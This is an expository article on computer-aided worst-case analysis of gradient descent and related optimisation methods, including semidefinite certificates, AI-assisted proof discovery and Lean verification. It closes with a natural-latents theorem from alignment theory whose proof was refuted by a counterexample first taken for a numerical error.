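### The worst function for one step

For h = 1, the maximum is 1/6. At the solution, all three vectors lie along a single line, so a function of one variable attains the maximum:

f(x) = x²/2 where |x| ≤ 1/3, and f(x) = |x|/3 − 1/18 where |x| > 1/3.

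In the original units, this function is quadratic near its minimum and linear with slope LR/3 beyond a distance of R/3. At x₀ = 1 the gradient is 1/3, so the step leads to x₁ = 2/3, where the function's value is 2/9 − 1/18 = 1/6.

Suppose the function had slope s, rather than 1/3, at distances greater than s from the minimiser. A steeper slope would make the function higher at any given distance, but would also make the step longer. As long as x₁ is still on the linear part, the error after one step is s(1 − s) − s²/2 = s − (3/2)s², which is largest at s = 1/3.

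### A certificate that fits on a page

The witness proves that the bound cannot be below 1/6. To prove that 1/6 is enough, only three of the six interpolation conditions are necessary. With x₁ = x₀ − g₀ substituted, they become:

- minimiser to x₀: f₀ ≤ ⟨g₀, x₀⟩ − ½|g₀|²
- minimiser to x₁: f₁ ≤ ⟨g₁, x₀⟩ − ⟨g₀, g₁⟩ − ½|g₁|²
- x₀ to x₁: f₁ ≤ f₀ − ½|g₀|² − ½|g₁|²

The last inequality starts as f₀ ≥ f₁ + ⟨g₁, g₀⟩ + ½|g₀ − g₁|², and the inner product cancels when the square is expanded.

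Multiply each inequality by 1/2 and add them. The terms in f₀ cancel, the two halves of f₁ combine, and the result is

f₁ ≤ ½⟨g₀ + g₁, x₀⟩ − ½|g₀|² − ½|g₁|² − ½⟨g₀, g₁⟩.

The right-hand side equals (1/6)|x₀|² minus the residual

(1/6)|x₀ − (3/2)(g₀ + g₁)|² + (1/8)|g₀ − g₁|².

To check this, multiply out the two squares and compare the coefficients:

| | ⟨x₀, x₀⟩ | ⟨x₀, g₀⟩ and ⟨x₀, g₁⟩ | ⟨g₀, g₀⟩ and ⟨g₁, g₁⟩ | ⟨g₀, g₁⟩ |
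|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with factor 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Square with factor 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| Sum | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Subtracting the bottom row from (1/6)|x₀|² gives the right-hand side of the inequality. Since squares are never negative and |x₀| is at most 1, f₁ is at most 1/6. The proof works in any number of dimensions.

The residual also helps identify a function that attains the bound. The error can equal 1/6 only if both squares are zero, which requires g₀ = g₁ and x₀ = 3g₀. So the gradient must be the same before and after the step, and equal to a third of the starting distance.

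The three weights of 1/2 are the dual multipliers of the interpolation conditions. Taylor and colleagues proved that if every step uses the newest gradient, this kind of SDP always has optimal multipliers, and the bound they give equals the maximum. In such cases, every tight bound therefore has a proof of this form.

The same weights also work for other step sizes. For any h from 0 to 3/2, they prove that the error after one step is at most 1/(4h + 2), with the residual

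|x₀ − (h + ½)(g₀ + g₁)|²/(4h + 2) + ((3 − 2h)/8)|g₀ − g₁|².

At h = 3/2 the bound is 1/8 and the second square disappears. For larger h its coefficient would be negative, so the proof fails. The bound also fails, because a step on x²/2 overshoots and leaves an error of (h − 1)²/2, which is above 1/8. For smaller h, the function with a linear part has an error above 1/8. The best step size for a single step is therefore h = 3/2, which reduces the worst-case error from 1/6 to 1/8.

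For N steps, Drori and Teboulle conjectured that one of these two kinds of function is always the worst case for any h between 0 and 2, and proved it for h up to 1. Taylor and colleagues then solved the SDP for 1,170 combinations of N and h, with up to 30 steps and 39 step sizes. Every maximum matched the conjecture to a relative error of about 10⁻⁷. This is much stronger evidence than 1,170 failed searches for a counterexample, because each maximum covers all smooth convex functions. The results still cover only those combinations, and a general theorem requires formulas for the multipliers.

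### An error estimate for the user

Someone who runs gradient descent usually doesn't know the function's minimum value, so they can't compute the error. *Implicit Primal-Dual Guarantees in Unconstrained First-Order Minimization* (Grimmer and Wang, 2026) shows that a proven bound on the error also bounds a quantity that the user can compute and that is never smaller than the error.

In the one-step example, the two inequalities that involve the minimiser give a lower limit on the minimum value, which depends on where the minimiser is. Taking the worst position within distance 1 of x₀ shows that the error is at most

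½(f₁ − f₀) + ½|g₀ + g₁| − ¼|g₀ + g₁|².

This expression never exceeds 1/6, and it equals 1/6 on the worst function. For x²/2, starting from 1, it is 0, so the user learns after one step that x₁ is a minimiser. A worst-case guarantee alone would show only that the error is at most 1/6.

### When the SDP is only an upper bound

The SDP for N steps is exact if the space has at least N + 2 dimensions. Vectors in a space of d dimensions have a Gram matrix of rank at most d, which restricts the matrix only when d < N + 2. In that case, an exact formulation must include the rank limit, which makes the problem non-convex again. In one dimension, for example, two numbers of absolute value 1 can have a product of 1 or −1 but not 0, so the average of two allowed Gram matrices may not be allowed. Without the rank limit, the SDP is a relaxation and still gives a valid upper bound. This bound may be exact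 in low dimensions too, as it is for one step of gradient descent, whose worst function has a single variable.

For some classes of functions, mathematicians know conditions that every function in the class satisfies but have not proved that every list satisfying them comes from such a function. Kamri, Hendrickx and Glineur (2025), in *Numerical Design of Optimized First-Order Algorithms*, point out that the SDP then still gives a valid upper bound, though perhaps not the exact worst case. The size of the gap between the bound and the worst case depends on the conditions, and relaxations used to verify neural networks can be very loose. One way to measure the gap is to solve a second problem with stricter conditions, whose maximum is a lower bound on the worst case. *Inexactly Smooth Performance Estimation and New Optimized Gradient Methods* (2026) does this for functions that satisfy a weaker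 form of smoothness.

Step sizes that depend on the function cause a different difficulty. If the algorithm moves to x₀ − tg₀ and chooses t after seeing the gradient, then t is also unknown. The conditions then contain products of unknowns, such as t⟨g₀, g₁⟩, which are not linear in the Gram matrix. The exactness theorem of Taylor and colleagues therefore covers fixed-step methods, whose coefficients are all set in advance. These include Nesterov's fast gradient method, which also uses earlier gradients, and the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum to each step.

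Solvers also satisfy the constraints only to within a small tolerance. A solver might report a maximum of 0.16666660 for the one-step problem, slightly below 1/6, and the witness would be a counterexample to this bound. Reported multipliers are also inexact. If they come out as 0.4999999 and 0.5000001, the terms in f₀ no longer cancel exactly, and the sum is not a proof until someone corrects the weights. Taylor and colleagues used a toolbox for verified semidefinite programming alongside the ordinary solvers. Judging by its title, *Lean-PEP* (2026) goes further, from such certificates to formally verified bounds.

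The semidefinite program grows with the number of steps. For fifty steps, it has 2,652 interpolation conditions and a matrix with 52 rows. A thousand steps would require about a million conditions.

### Choosing the step sizes

Finding the worst function for given step sizes is a convex problem, but finding the step sizes that minimize the worst-case error is not, because the certificate then contains products of two unknowns, the multipliers and the step sizes. Kamri and colleagues show that for two steps of gradient descent, the worst-case error as a function of the step sizes has a global minimum and a separate local minimum. They tried a method that alternates between finding the best certificate for the current step sizes and the best step sizes for the current certificate. Starting from h = 1 for both steps, it stopped at a point that was neither minimum.

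Branch-and-bound, which eliminates regions as in the search for the spike, avoids this trap but needs much more computation. According to *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers have used it to solve the problem numerically for gradient descent with up to 25 steps. A search may miss the best step sizes, but the guarantee still holds because the SDP gives the worst case for whatever step sizes the search finds.

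### Inexact, random and compressed gradients

*U-Examples* (2026), a survey of worst-case instances, says performance estimation is routine with current software but limited to first-order methods (which use only function values and gradients) on convex and related classes of functions. Within those limits, researchers have extended it well beyond plain gradient descent.

The simplest extension allows errors in the gradient. Suppose the algorithm uses a vector d instead of the true gradient g, with |d − g| ≤ δ|g|. Squaring both sides gives one more linear condition on the Gram matrix. Vernimmen and Glineur (2025), in *Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods*, computed worst cases for 50 steps with this condition and found that none of the standard methods was particularly robust. For example, with h = 1.5 and δ = 0.4, if the gradient used for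 x²/2 is 40% too large at every step, each step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by 1.1. Dividing all step sizes by 1 + δ gave much better guarantees.

Ordinary rounding did far less harm in their experiments. They trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and rounded each component of the gradient so coarsely that it could be wrong by up to half. No method became significantly worse. Some combination of function and errors attains the worst-case bound, but rounding on a real dataset need not resemble that combination.

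Random errors need a different treatment. In stochastic gradient descent, each gradient contains noise that averages to zero, and the goal is to bound the expected error. Treating the noise as an adversary's choice gives a valid but pessimistic bound. If the noise has n possible values at each step, a program can instead include every possible run, but there are nᴺ runs after N steps.

*Computer-Aided Analyses of Stochastic First-Order Methods, via Interpolation Conditions for Stochastic Optimization* (Rubbens, Colla and Hendrickx, 2025) uses the expected values of the inner products as unknowns. Since the noise averages to zero and is uncorrelated with everything before it, its expected inner product with any earlier point or gradient is 0. This adds linear conditions to the SDP, whose size grows only in proportion to N.

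The SDP requires the interpolation conditions to hold only on average. One outcome of the noise may violate them if another compensates, and different outcomes may fit different functions, whereas a real run has a single f. The SDP is therefore a relaxation. Rubbens and colleagues tighten it by adding correlated copies of the run that must all fit the same function. For N steps, it becomes exact with 2ᴺ copies, which is about a thousand for ten steps and about a billion for thirty. The worst noise takes just two equally likely values at each step. In many of their numerical tests, however, the small SDP already gave the tight bound.

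Compression is another source of error. When many machines train a model together, they often compress their gradients to reduce communication. Error feedback records what the compression removed and adds it to the next message. A newer variant, EF21, sends compressed corrections to a running estimate of the gradient. Researchers had proved upper bounds for both methods, but mostly without showing that the bounds were tight, so comparing them did not settle which method was better.

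In *Tight analyses of first-order methods with error feedback*, Berg Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2025) compared them exactly for a single machine and functions whose curvature is at least μ. They looked for a measure of error that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, whatever the function. For each candidate factor, they used an SDP to determine whether a broad family of measures contains a suitable one, and they narrowed down the smallest possible factor by repeatedly halving the interval.

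The best factors for error feedback and EF21 agreed to within about 10⁻⁵ across a fine grid of settings, although the two methods have different designs. The remaining difference could have been real or due to solver tolerance, but Berg Thomsen and colleagues then proved that the two factors are identical with the best step size. They also found that plain compressed gradient descent, without feedback, is better than both on a single machine. That ranking does not extend to several machines, where plain compression can fail to converge.

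Their formula shows how much compression can slow convergence. Suppose L = 1, μ = 0.1, and the compression may change a vector by up to half its length. The best guaranteed factor with error feedback is then 0.885 per step, compared with 0.669 for gradient descent without compression. Reducing the error measure by a factor of 1,000 takes 57 steps in the worst case instead of 18.

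## From solver output to a theorem about optimisation algorithms

A semidefinite program finds the worst case of gradient descent for one step size and one number of steps N, and the solver returns the proof as a list of decimals. A theorem needs a formula that covers every N. Researchers usually solve the program for several values of N, guess formulas for the multipliers, and check by algebra that these satisfy the certificate identity. They then have to prove, for every N, that the multipliers are nonnegative and that the residual is a sum of squares. The guessing often fails at first because the solver's multipliers show no pattern, even when simple formulas exist.

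### Many certificates for the same bound

Take one step with h = 1 and L = R = 1, for which the worst-case error is 1/6. Three interpolation conditions with weights of 1/2 prove this bound. A fourth condition, from x₁ to x₀, requires f₁ to be at least f₀ − |g₀|² + ½|g₀ − g₁|². Including it gives infinitely many certificates, one for each number a from 0 to 1/2:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| minimiser to x₀ | a |
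| minimiser to x₁ | 1 − a |
| x₀ to x₁ | 1 − a |
| x₁ to x₀ | 1 − 2a |

The residual is then

(1/6)|x₀ − 3ag₀ − 3(1 − a)g₁|² + a(1 − 3a/2)|g₀ − g₁|².

Setting a = 1/2 gives the three weights of 1/2. Setting a = 0 gives a shorter proof, in which the conditions add up to f₁ ≤ ⟨g₁, x₀⟩ − (3/2)|g₁|² and the residual is a single square. Interior-point solvers, the usual kind for semidefinite programs, tend to return a value of a between these, with all four weights positive. With more steps, the choice of weights can be much freer, and the solver may return unrelated certificates for neighbouring values of N.

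Drori and Teboulle removed this freedom by allowing only two kinds of condition: from the minimiser to each point, and from each point to the next. Kim (2024), in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, identifies this restriction as the reason they could guess a formula. For one step, it leaves only a = 1/2. For more steps, the weights on the conditions from each point to the next are:

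| N | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250, 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.167, 0.400, 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.286, 0.500, 0.800 |

The last row is 1/8, 2/7, 3/6, 4/5, and the i-th weight in every row is i/(2N + 1 − i). The other weights follow because the function values must cancel. These formulas do not depend on h, and Drori and Teboulle built their proof for h up to 1 from them.

### Twelve years from conjecture to proof

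Drori and Teboulle conjectured in 2012 that, for h between 0 and 2, the worst-case error after N steps is half the larger of 1/(2Nh + 1) and (1 − h)²ᴺ. The first expression comes from the function with a linear part, and the second from x²/2. Their proof did not extend to all step sizes above 1, because certificates with only those two kinds of condition do not always exist for such step sizes.

Even with two steps, the bound is true but has no certificate of the restricted form when h is between about 1.5955 and 1.6058. The weights 1/4 and 2/3 leave a sum of squares only up to the lower value, while the function with a linear part remains the worst case up to the upper value. A failed guess about the form of the proof is therefore not evidence against the bound.

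Kim proved the conjecture for all h between 0 and 2 in December 2024, along with the version that Taylor and colleagues had proposed for functions with a minimum curvature. The proof starts from a different question, which is how large the final gradient can be given the error at the starting point. Some certificates for this question convert into certificates for the original one when the order of the algorithm's coefficients is reversed. Reversing the order doesn't change gradient descent with a constant step size. Other researchers had recently answered the gradient question exactly. Kim proved their result again with a choice of multipliers that appeared to leave no freedom, and then converted the certificate. The algebra is so long that Kim published MATLAB code to check it instead of writing it out.

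In October 2024, Grimmer, Shu and Wang reported a similar pattern, in which one particular constant step size for each number of steps N seemed to satisfy a joint bound on the final error, gradient and distance from the minimiser. They could prove it only for one and two steps. Less than two years later, Zhao (2026) proved it for every N in *Constant Steps Are s-Composable*. The certificate is a combination of 2N − 1 simple matrices with explicit weights. Much of the proof shows that these weights are positive for every N, which no finite table of solver results could establish.

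### The optimised gradient method

Drori and Teboulle also used the semidefinite program to look for a better algorithm. They allowed each new point to depend on all earlier gradients, with coefficients fixed in advance. For two steps, the best method is

x₁ = x₀ − 1.6180g₀ and x₂ = x₀ − 1.7524g₀ − 1.7867g₁.

A reader might recognise 1.6180 as the golden ratio, but the other coefficients are harder to identify. Drori and Teboulle had only numerical values. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler later found the closed form, which researchers call the optimised gradient method (OGM). It uses a sequence that starts with θ₀ = 1 and continues with

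θₙ = (1 + √(1 + 4θₙ₋₁²))/2,

except that the last term, θ_N, has an 8 in place of the 4. The algorithm keeps a second point z, which starts at x₀ and moves by −2θₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁ at step n. The new xₙ is a weighted average of z and an ordinary gradient step from xₙ₋₁. The gradient step has weight θₙ₋₁²/θₙ², doubled at the last step. A computer can run the method without storing all the earlier gradients or a triangular table of coefficients.

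With L = R = 1, the method's worst-case error after N steps is 1/(2θ_N²). For one step, θ₁ = 2 and the method is gradient descent with h = 3/2, whose worst-case error is 1/8. For ten steps, the worst-case error is 0.0063, compared with 0.0238 for gradient descent with h = 1. As N grows, the method's worst-case error falls in proportion to 1/N², while that of gradient descent with h = 1 falls in proportion to 1/N.

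Yoel Drori later proved that no deterministic algorithm that uses only function values and gradients has a better guarantee than OGM in high dimensions. Grimmer, Jo and Park (2026), in *On Minimax Optimality and Uniqueness of Fixed-Step First-Order Methods*, proved that OGM is the only fixed-step method that attains this optimum when the space has at least N + 2 dimensions. The pattern could be found partly because the optimal coefficients, unlike the multipliers in many certificates, are unique.

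### Searching for an algorithm and its proof together

Analysing a given algorithm is a convex problem, but designing one is not, because the certificate identity then contains products of multipliers and step sizes. In the one-step problem, the condition from the minimiser to x₁ has multiplier b and includes the term h⟨g₀, g₁⟩, so the identity contains bh⟨g₀, g₁⟩. The pairs b = 1, h = 0 and b = 0, h = 2 both give bh = 0, but their average, b = 1/2 and h = 1, gives bh = 1/2, so the average of two valid solutions may not be valid. A change of variables led to a convex problem for OGM, but many other design problems have no known convex reformulation.

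The design problem is to find the algorithm with the smallest worst-case error, which means minimising over algorithms the maximum error over functions. Duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum over certificates, leaving a single minimisation over the algorithm and its proof together. Every allowed point is an algorithm with a valid guarantee, but local search over these points can't rule out another algorithm with a better one.

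BnB-PEP (branch-and-bound performance estimation programming) adds this missing part. It first solves the convex problem for a known algorithm, then improves the algorithm and certificate by local search, and finally runs branch-and-bound, which eliminates boxes of possible values, as in the search for the spike. Within a box, linear inequalities limit the value of each product, and the relaxed problem gives a lower bound on the guarantee of every algorithm there. When the lowest of these bounds is close enough to the best guarantee found, the algorithm that achieves it is globally optimal up to the solver's tolerance. The computation required grows quickly with N, because the numbers of coefficients and multipliers both increase roughly with N².

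### GPT-5 and the step-size condition

Language models can also look for the combination of inequalities directly. A well-known example from 2025 concerns gradient descent. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines when each step lowers the function by no more than the step before. If this fails, a user who sees little progress may stop just before a large improvement.

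The first version of their paper proved that the property holds for step sizes up to 1/L and gave a counterexample for every step size between 1.75/L and 2/L. With L = 1, the counterexample uses the function that equals x²/2 up to x = 1 and the line x − 1/2 after that. Starting from −1.8 with a step size of 1.8, the function values are 1.62, 0.94 and about 0.065, so the first step lowers the function by 0.68 and the second by about 0.875. A later version, with Zamani as a third author, proved the property for step sizes up to 1.75/L, so this condition is tight.

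On August 20, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI uploaded the first version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the condition. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which improved on the first version's bound but was weaker than the tight one. The tight result was already public, and Bubeck had chosen the paper to see whether the model could find it independently. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that the model had not searched the web. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompt and the full proof.

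Comparing the two proofs as certificates shows where the difference comes from. Let L = 1, let h be the step size, and write Sᵢⱼ for the slack in the interpolation condition from xᵢ to xⱼ, which is never negative:

Sᵢⱼ = fᵢ − fⱼ − ⟨gⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ⟩ − ½|gᵢ − gⱼ|².

The first decrease minus the second is f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂. GPT-5's argument is equivalent to the identity

f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ = 2S₀₁ + S₁₀ + S₂₁ + (3/2 − h)|g₀ − g₁|² + ½|g₁ − g₂|².

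Every term on the right is nonnegative if h is at most 3/2. The tight proof uses weights of 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2:

f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ = (3/2)S₀₁ + ½S₂₀ + ½S₂₁ + (7/8 − h/2)|g₀ − g₁|² + ½|g₂ − ½(g₀ + g₁)|².

This works up to h = 7/4. The important addition is S₂₀, which compares the last point with the first. GPT-5 compared only neighbouring points. With that restriction, the weights must be 2, 1 and 1, and no certificate works beyond h = 3/2. Solving the semidefinite program at h = 1.6 with all the conditions would have shown that a better result was possible.

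Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found the 1.5/L proof in a few hours and that most would have needed a few days. Bubeck and colleagues report that internal OpenAI models, which could reason for a few hours, derived 1.75/L when given only the question.

### Simpler certificates

A bound can have many certificates, and choosing among them is itself an optimisation problem. In *Finding Simple Proofs for First-Order Optimization*, Berg Thomsen, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) first solve the semidefinite program for the best bound. They then search for a certificate that proves this bound, or a slightly weaker one, with fewer conditions or a simpler residual.

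Testing every subset of conditions finds the smallest proof but is practical only for small problems. One step of gradient descent has six conditions and 64 subsets, while ten steps have 132 conditions and about 5 × 10³⁹ subsets. A faster method is to minimise the sum of the weights. This is a convex problem, and its solution often sets many weights to zero. For the one-step certificates above, the sum is 3 − 3a, so this method selects a = 1/2 and recovers the three weights of 1/2. The certificate with a = 0 also uses three conditions but has one square instead of two. Berg Thomsen and colleagues therefore count conditions and residual terms separately.

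The sum of the weights also penalises a few large weights more than many small ones. Other versions of the method solve the problem repeatedly and increase the penalty on weights that are already small, which pushes them towards zero. The researchers also search for intermediate lemmas, new inequalities that follow from a few of the original conditions. For proximal methods, which handle functions that may have corners, this search recovered Lyapunov functions, quantities that never increase from one step to the next and limit the final error. Proving that such a quantity does not increase in a general step proves the bound for every N, without a separate certificate for each.

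### AutoOPT and Peppy

Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, combine these steps in a system called AutoOPT. An AI agent asks the researcher which functions and measure of error to consider, then writes the code for BnB-PEP. A language model uses the numerical results to propose formulas for the algorithm and its multipliers. It then rewrites the algorithm to use little memory and turns the certificate into a Lyapunov proof. Another agent formalises the proof in Lean. The researchers have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

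One result is an algorithm that makes the final gradient small. The numerical data covered 1 to 25 steps, but branch-and-bound had certified only the first five cases as globally optimal, and the other twenty were local optima. The language model nevertheless found formulas for every number of steps N. With L = R = 1, they guarantee that the squared length of the final gradient is at most ϖ⁴/(N + 1)⁴, where ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant. The previous best bound was about 1.35 times as large.

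The Lean proof established this guarantee, but not that the algorithm was optimal. Soon afterwards, Grimmer and colleagues proved that it is the only optimal fixed-step method for this measure when the space has at least N + 2 dimensions. The formulas had therefore identified the global optimum, even though most of the data came from local search. If a language model had fitted a pattern to worse local optima, it could still have produced a correct guarantee, but for a suboptimal algorithm.

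Peppy, another workflow from 2026, starts from a known algorithm instead of designing a new one. As Kim and colleagues describe it, it uses a conventional software package to solve performance estimation problems for particular values of N. It then combines parts of the certificates into a Lyapunov function and simplifies the result into formulas, with symbolic checks along the way. According to *Lean-PEP*, Peppy also offers a route to formalisation in Lean.

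### What it takes to verify a rounded certificate

Lean-PEP converts numerical certificates into theorems that Lean can verify. Its main example is two steps of the proximal gradient method, which minimises a sum F = f + h. Here f is smooth and convex, while h is convex but may have corners. Each step moves along the negative gradient of f to a point y, then chooses the z that minimises h(z) + (L/2)|z − y|². The proved bound on the final error is

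62500/499999 × LR² = (1/8 + 1/3999992) × LR².

The tight value is LR²/8, from a theorem of Teboulle and Vaisbourd that gives LR²/(4N) for N steps. An example with L = R = 1, f = 0 and h(x) = |x|/4 shows that no smaller value is possible. Starting from x = 1, each step reduces x by 1/4, so after two steps x is 1/2 and F is 1/8 above its minimum. For the same L and R, ordinary gradient descent on a smooth function with step size 1 has a smaller worst-case error of 1/10 after two steps.

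The excess of 1/3999992 comes from rounding the solver's decimals to fractions. In a tight certificate, the residual is exactly zero in the worst case, so even a tiny rounding error can make it negative there. For example, x² − 2xy + y² is a square, so it is never negative, but x² − 2.000001xy + y² is negative at x = y = 1. Increasing the coefficient of x² to 1.000002 makes the expression nonnegative. Similarly, weakening the bound slightly can keep the residual in an optimisation certificate nonnegative after rounding.

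Rounding every number separately would also break the equations that make the function values cancel. Lean-PEP therefore rounds only some of the multipliers and solves nine equations exactly for the rest. It then calculates the residual in exact fractions and tries to write it as a sum of squares. If this fails, the program tries another denominator, up to 64 in all. In the main example it rejected the denominator 500,000 and accepted 499,999. One eighth of 499,999 is 62,499.875, which rounds up to 62,500, so the proved bound is two parts in a million larger than the tight one.

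Lean then makes two checks. The first is algebraic and confirms that the multipliers are nonnegative, the residual is a sum of squares, and both sides of the certificate identity agree exactly. The second compares the submitted conditions and objective with a fixed description of the intended algorithm. A general theorem, proved once, shows that every real run of the algorithm satisfies these conditions.

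The algebraic check alone would accept a useless proof. In one test, the researchers replaced a genuine condition with the assumption that the final error is at most 0. Giving this assumption a weight of 1 then yields an error bound of 0 with no residual. The algebra is correct, but the conditions no longer describe the proximal gradient method, so the comparison with the intended algorithm rejects the certificate.

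The researchers ran the two-step problem with eight solver settings to test whether the process depends on one lucky set of decimals. The runs produced seven distinct numerical outputs, and Lean verified a bound slightly above 1/8 for each. Verification took between 46 and 69 seconds per output.

A correct guess at the tight value can remove the small loss that comes from rounding. For one step of gradient descent, the original rounded certificate proved a worst-case error bound of 83333/499997, just above 1/6. Setting the target to exactly 1/6 produced an exact certificate for that value.

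## A natural latents theorem undone by a counterexample first taken for rounding error

The semidefinite programs for gradient descent return a global maximum with a certificate. Many inequalities in alignment theory concern probability distributions, and finding their worst case is not a convex problem, so researchers usually write a proof by hand and run a local search as a check. In 2025, two pairs of researchers ran such checks on a theorem about natural latents. Both found violations and first took them for numerical errors, but the violations were real and the proof was wrong.

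### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but does not observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. The paper's examples include translation between humans and AI systems, and between an old scientific theory and its successor. The only requirement on Bob's latent is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

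Alice has the guarantee exactly when her latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. Redundancy is necessary because Bob's latent might be X₁ or X₂ itself. Each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each. Redundancy is also sufficient, because Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common and so determines anything that each of them determines separately. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the temperature is a natural latent of two distant regions.

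Exact natural latents hardly ever exist in practice. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* points out that one percent of noise is enough to destroy them. The useful definitions therefore allow an error ε. A stochastic natural latent Λ satisfies three conditions:

- mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε
- redundancy from X₂: I(X₁;Λ|X₂) ≤ ε
- redundancy from X₁: I(X₂;Λ|X₁) ≤ ε

A deterministic natural latent satisfies the same mediation condition, but the other two conditions become H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε. These are stricter because they require either observable alone to nearly determine Λ, whereas the stochastic version requires only that the second observable add little to what the first reveals about Λ.

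A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Suppose there are 100 equally likely temperatures, 50 cold and 50 warm. Fog and goose pimples each appear in the cold and not in the warm, with an independent 1% chance of error. The exact temperature then has a mediation error of 0 and redundancy errors of 0.060 bits, so it is a good stochastic natural latent. It is a poor deterministic one, because observing the mirror leaves 5.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The coarser variable "cold or warm" also has a mediation error of 0, and observing either the mirror or the skin leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it.

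*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the bias of a die in the same way. A thousand rolls determine the bias to reasonable precision, and so do another thousand, but its later digits stay uncertain.

### The bounty and the August proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that such a coarser variable always exists. They conjectured that if two observables X₁ and X₂ have a stochastic natural latent with error ε, they also have a deterministic one with error at most a modest constant times ε. This is true when ε is 0. The possible values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into matching blocks, and the two are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic natural latent is that label plus irrelevant noise.

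On August 22, 2025 they published their own proof, with a constant of 9, and closed the bounty. The proof first replaces Λ with a latent that satisfies one redundancy condition exactly and the other two conditions to within 9ε. It then considers the latents whose three errors are all no larger, and picks one for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. Calculus shows that any two overlapping values of this latent imply the same distribution of one observable. Merging those values increases none of the errors and leaves a deterministic natural latent.

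The first part was essential because the latents Wentworth and Lorell had found by numerical optimisation often lacked the structure that makes merging possible. This first part relied on a lemma they had published the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025).

Resampling means replacing the value of Λ with a new one, Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. In the bathroom example, someone looks only at the mirror and picks a temperature at random, using the probabilities implied by what they see. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly 0. The lemma shows that the other, I(X₂;Λ′|X₁), is at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε and no combination of values has probability 0. It does not assume mediation.

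Its proof has three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed extra value. This multiplies every error in the lemma by p and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it is enough to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.
2. For small errors, replace the KL divergence D(P‖Q) with 2Σ(√P − √Q)², the leading term of its expansion.
3. Treat the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. The root of Σ(√P − √Q)² is then an ordinary distance, and the triangle inequality applies. The path from one end to the other has three stretches, each at most √(ε/2) long on average. The whole distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

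Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest new error they found was about 4 times the sum of the two old errors, or about 8ε when the two are equal. But in the solutions with a ratio near 4, one old error was five to ten times the other, so they expected the true constant to be about 4 and saw a way to shorten the path in the third step. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the largest ratio was about 1, except along one stretch of the curve that they could not explain.

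### A day spent looking for a bug

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty. When the proof appeared, they decided to study it and try to improve the constant, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They wanted numerical support for a smaller constant before trying to prove one. Instead, their program reported cases in which the new error was more than 9 times the larger of the old errors.

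By then they had worked through the proof and were confident of every step. Gillen wrote in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that he "was totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day trying to trace it in his code. The code used numpy, a Python library that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and did occasionally produce rounding errors. He and Harwood then recomputed the cases with sympy, which can calculate to as many digits as the user chooses. The violation remained, with a ratio above 10, and they posted it in October 2025.

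Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had found similar cases before, with almost all of the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. The suspicion was reasonable, since floating-point arithmetic is prone to error when probabilities are very small. Recalculating with more digits would have settled the question, because only a real violation would have remained.

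### From a ratio of 10 to no limit at all

With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen strengthened the example until the ratio had no upper limit. The strengthened code has parameters a, b, c and r. The following distribution over three binary variables satisfies the code's constraint on the parameters and has the same limiting ratio:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability with Λ = 0 | Probability with Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
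| 0 | 0 | a | a |
| 1 | 0 | rb | b |
| 0 | 1 | c | c |
| 1 | 1 | all the rest | c |

The posted values are a = 0.25, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20,000,000. Floating-point arithmetic can represent 10⁻⁹⁰ but rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1. A single rounding error in a term near 1/2 is more than 10⁶⁴ times as large as the errors the program is meant to compute. Working out the small differences by algebra first avoids the problem. For example, v − u can replace ln((1 − u)/(1 − v)) when u and v are tiny.

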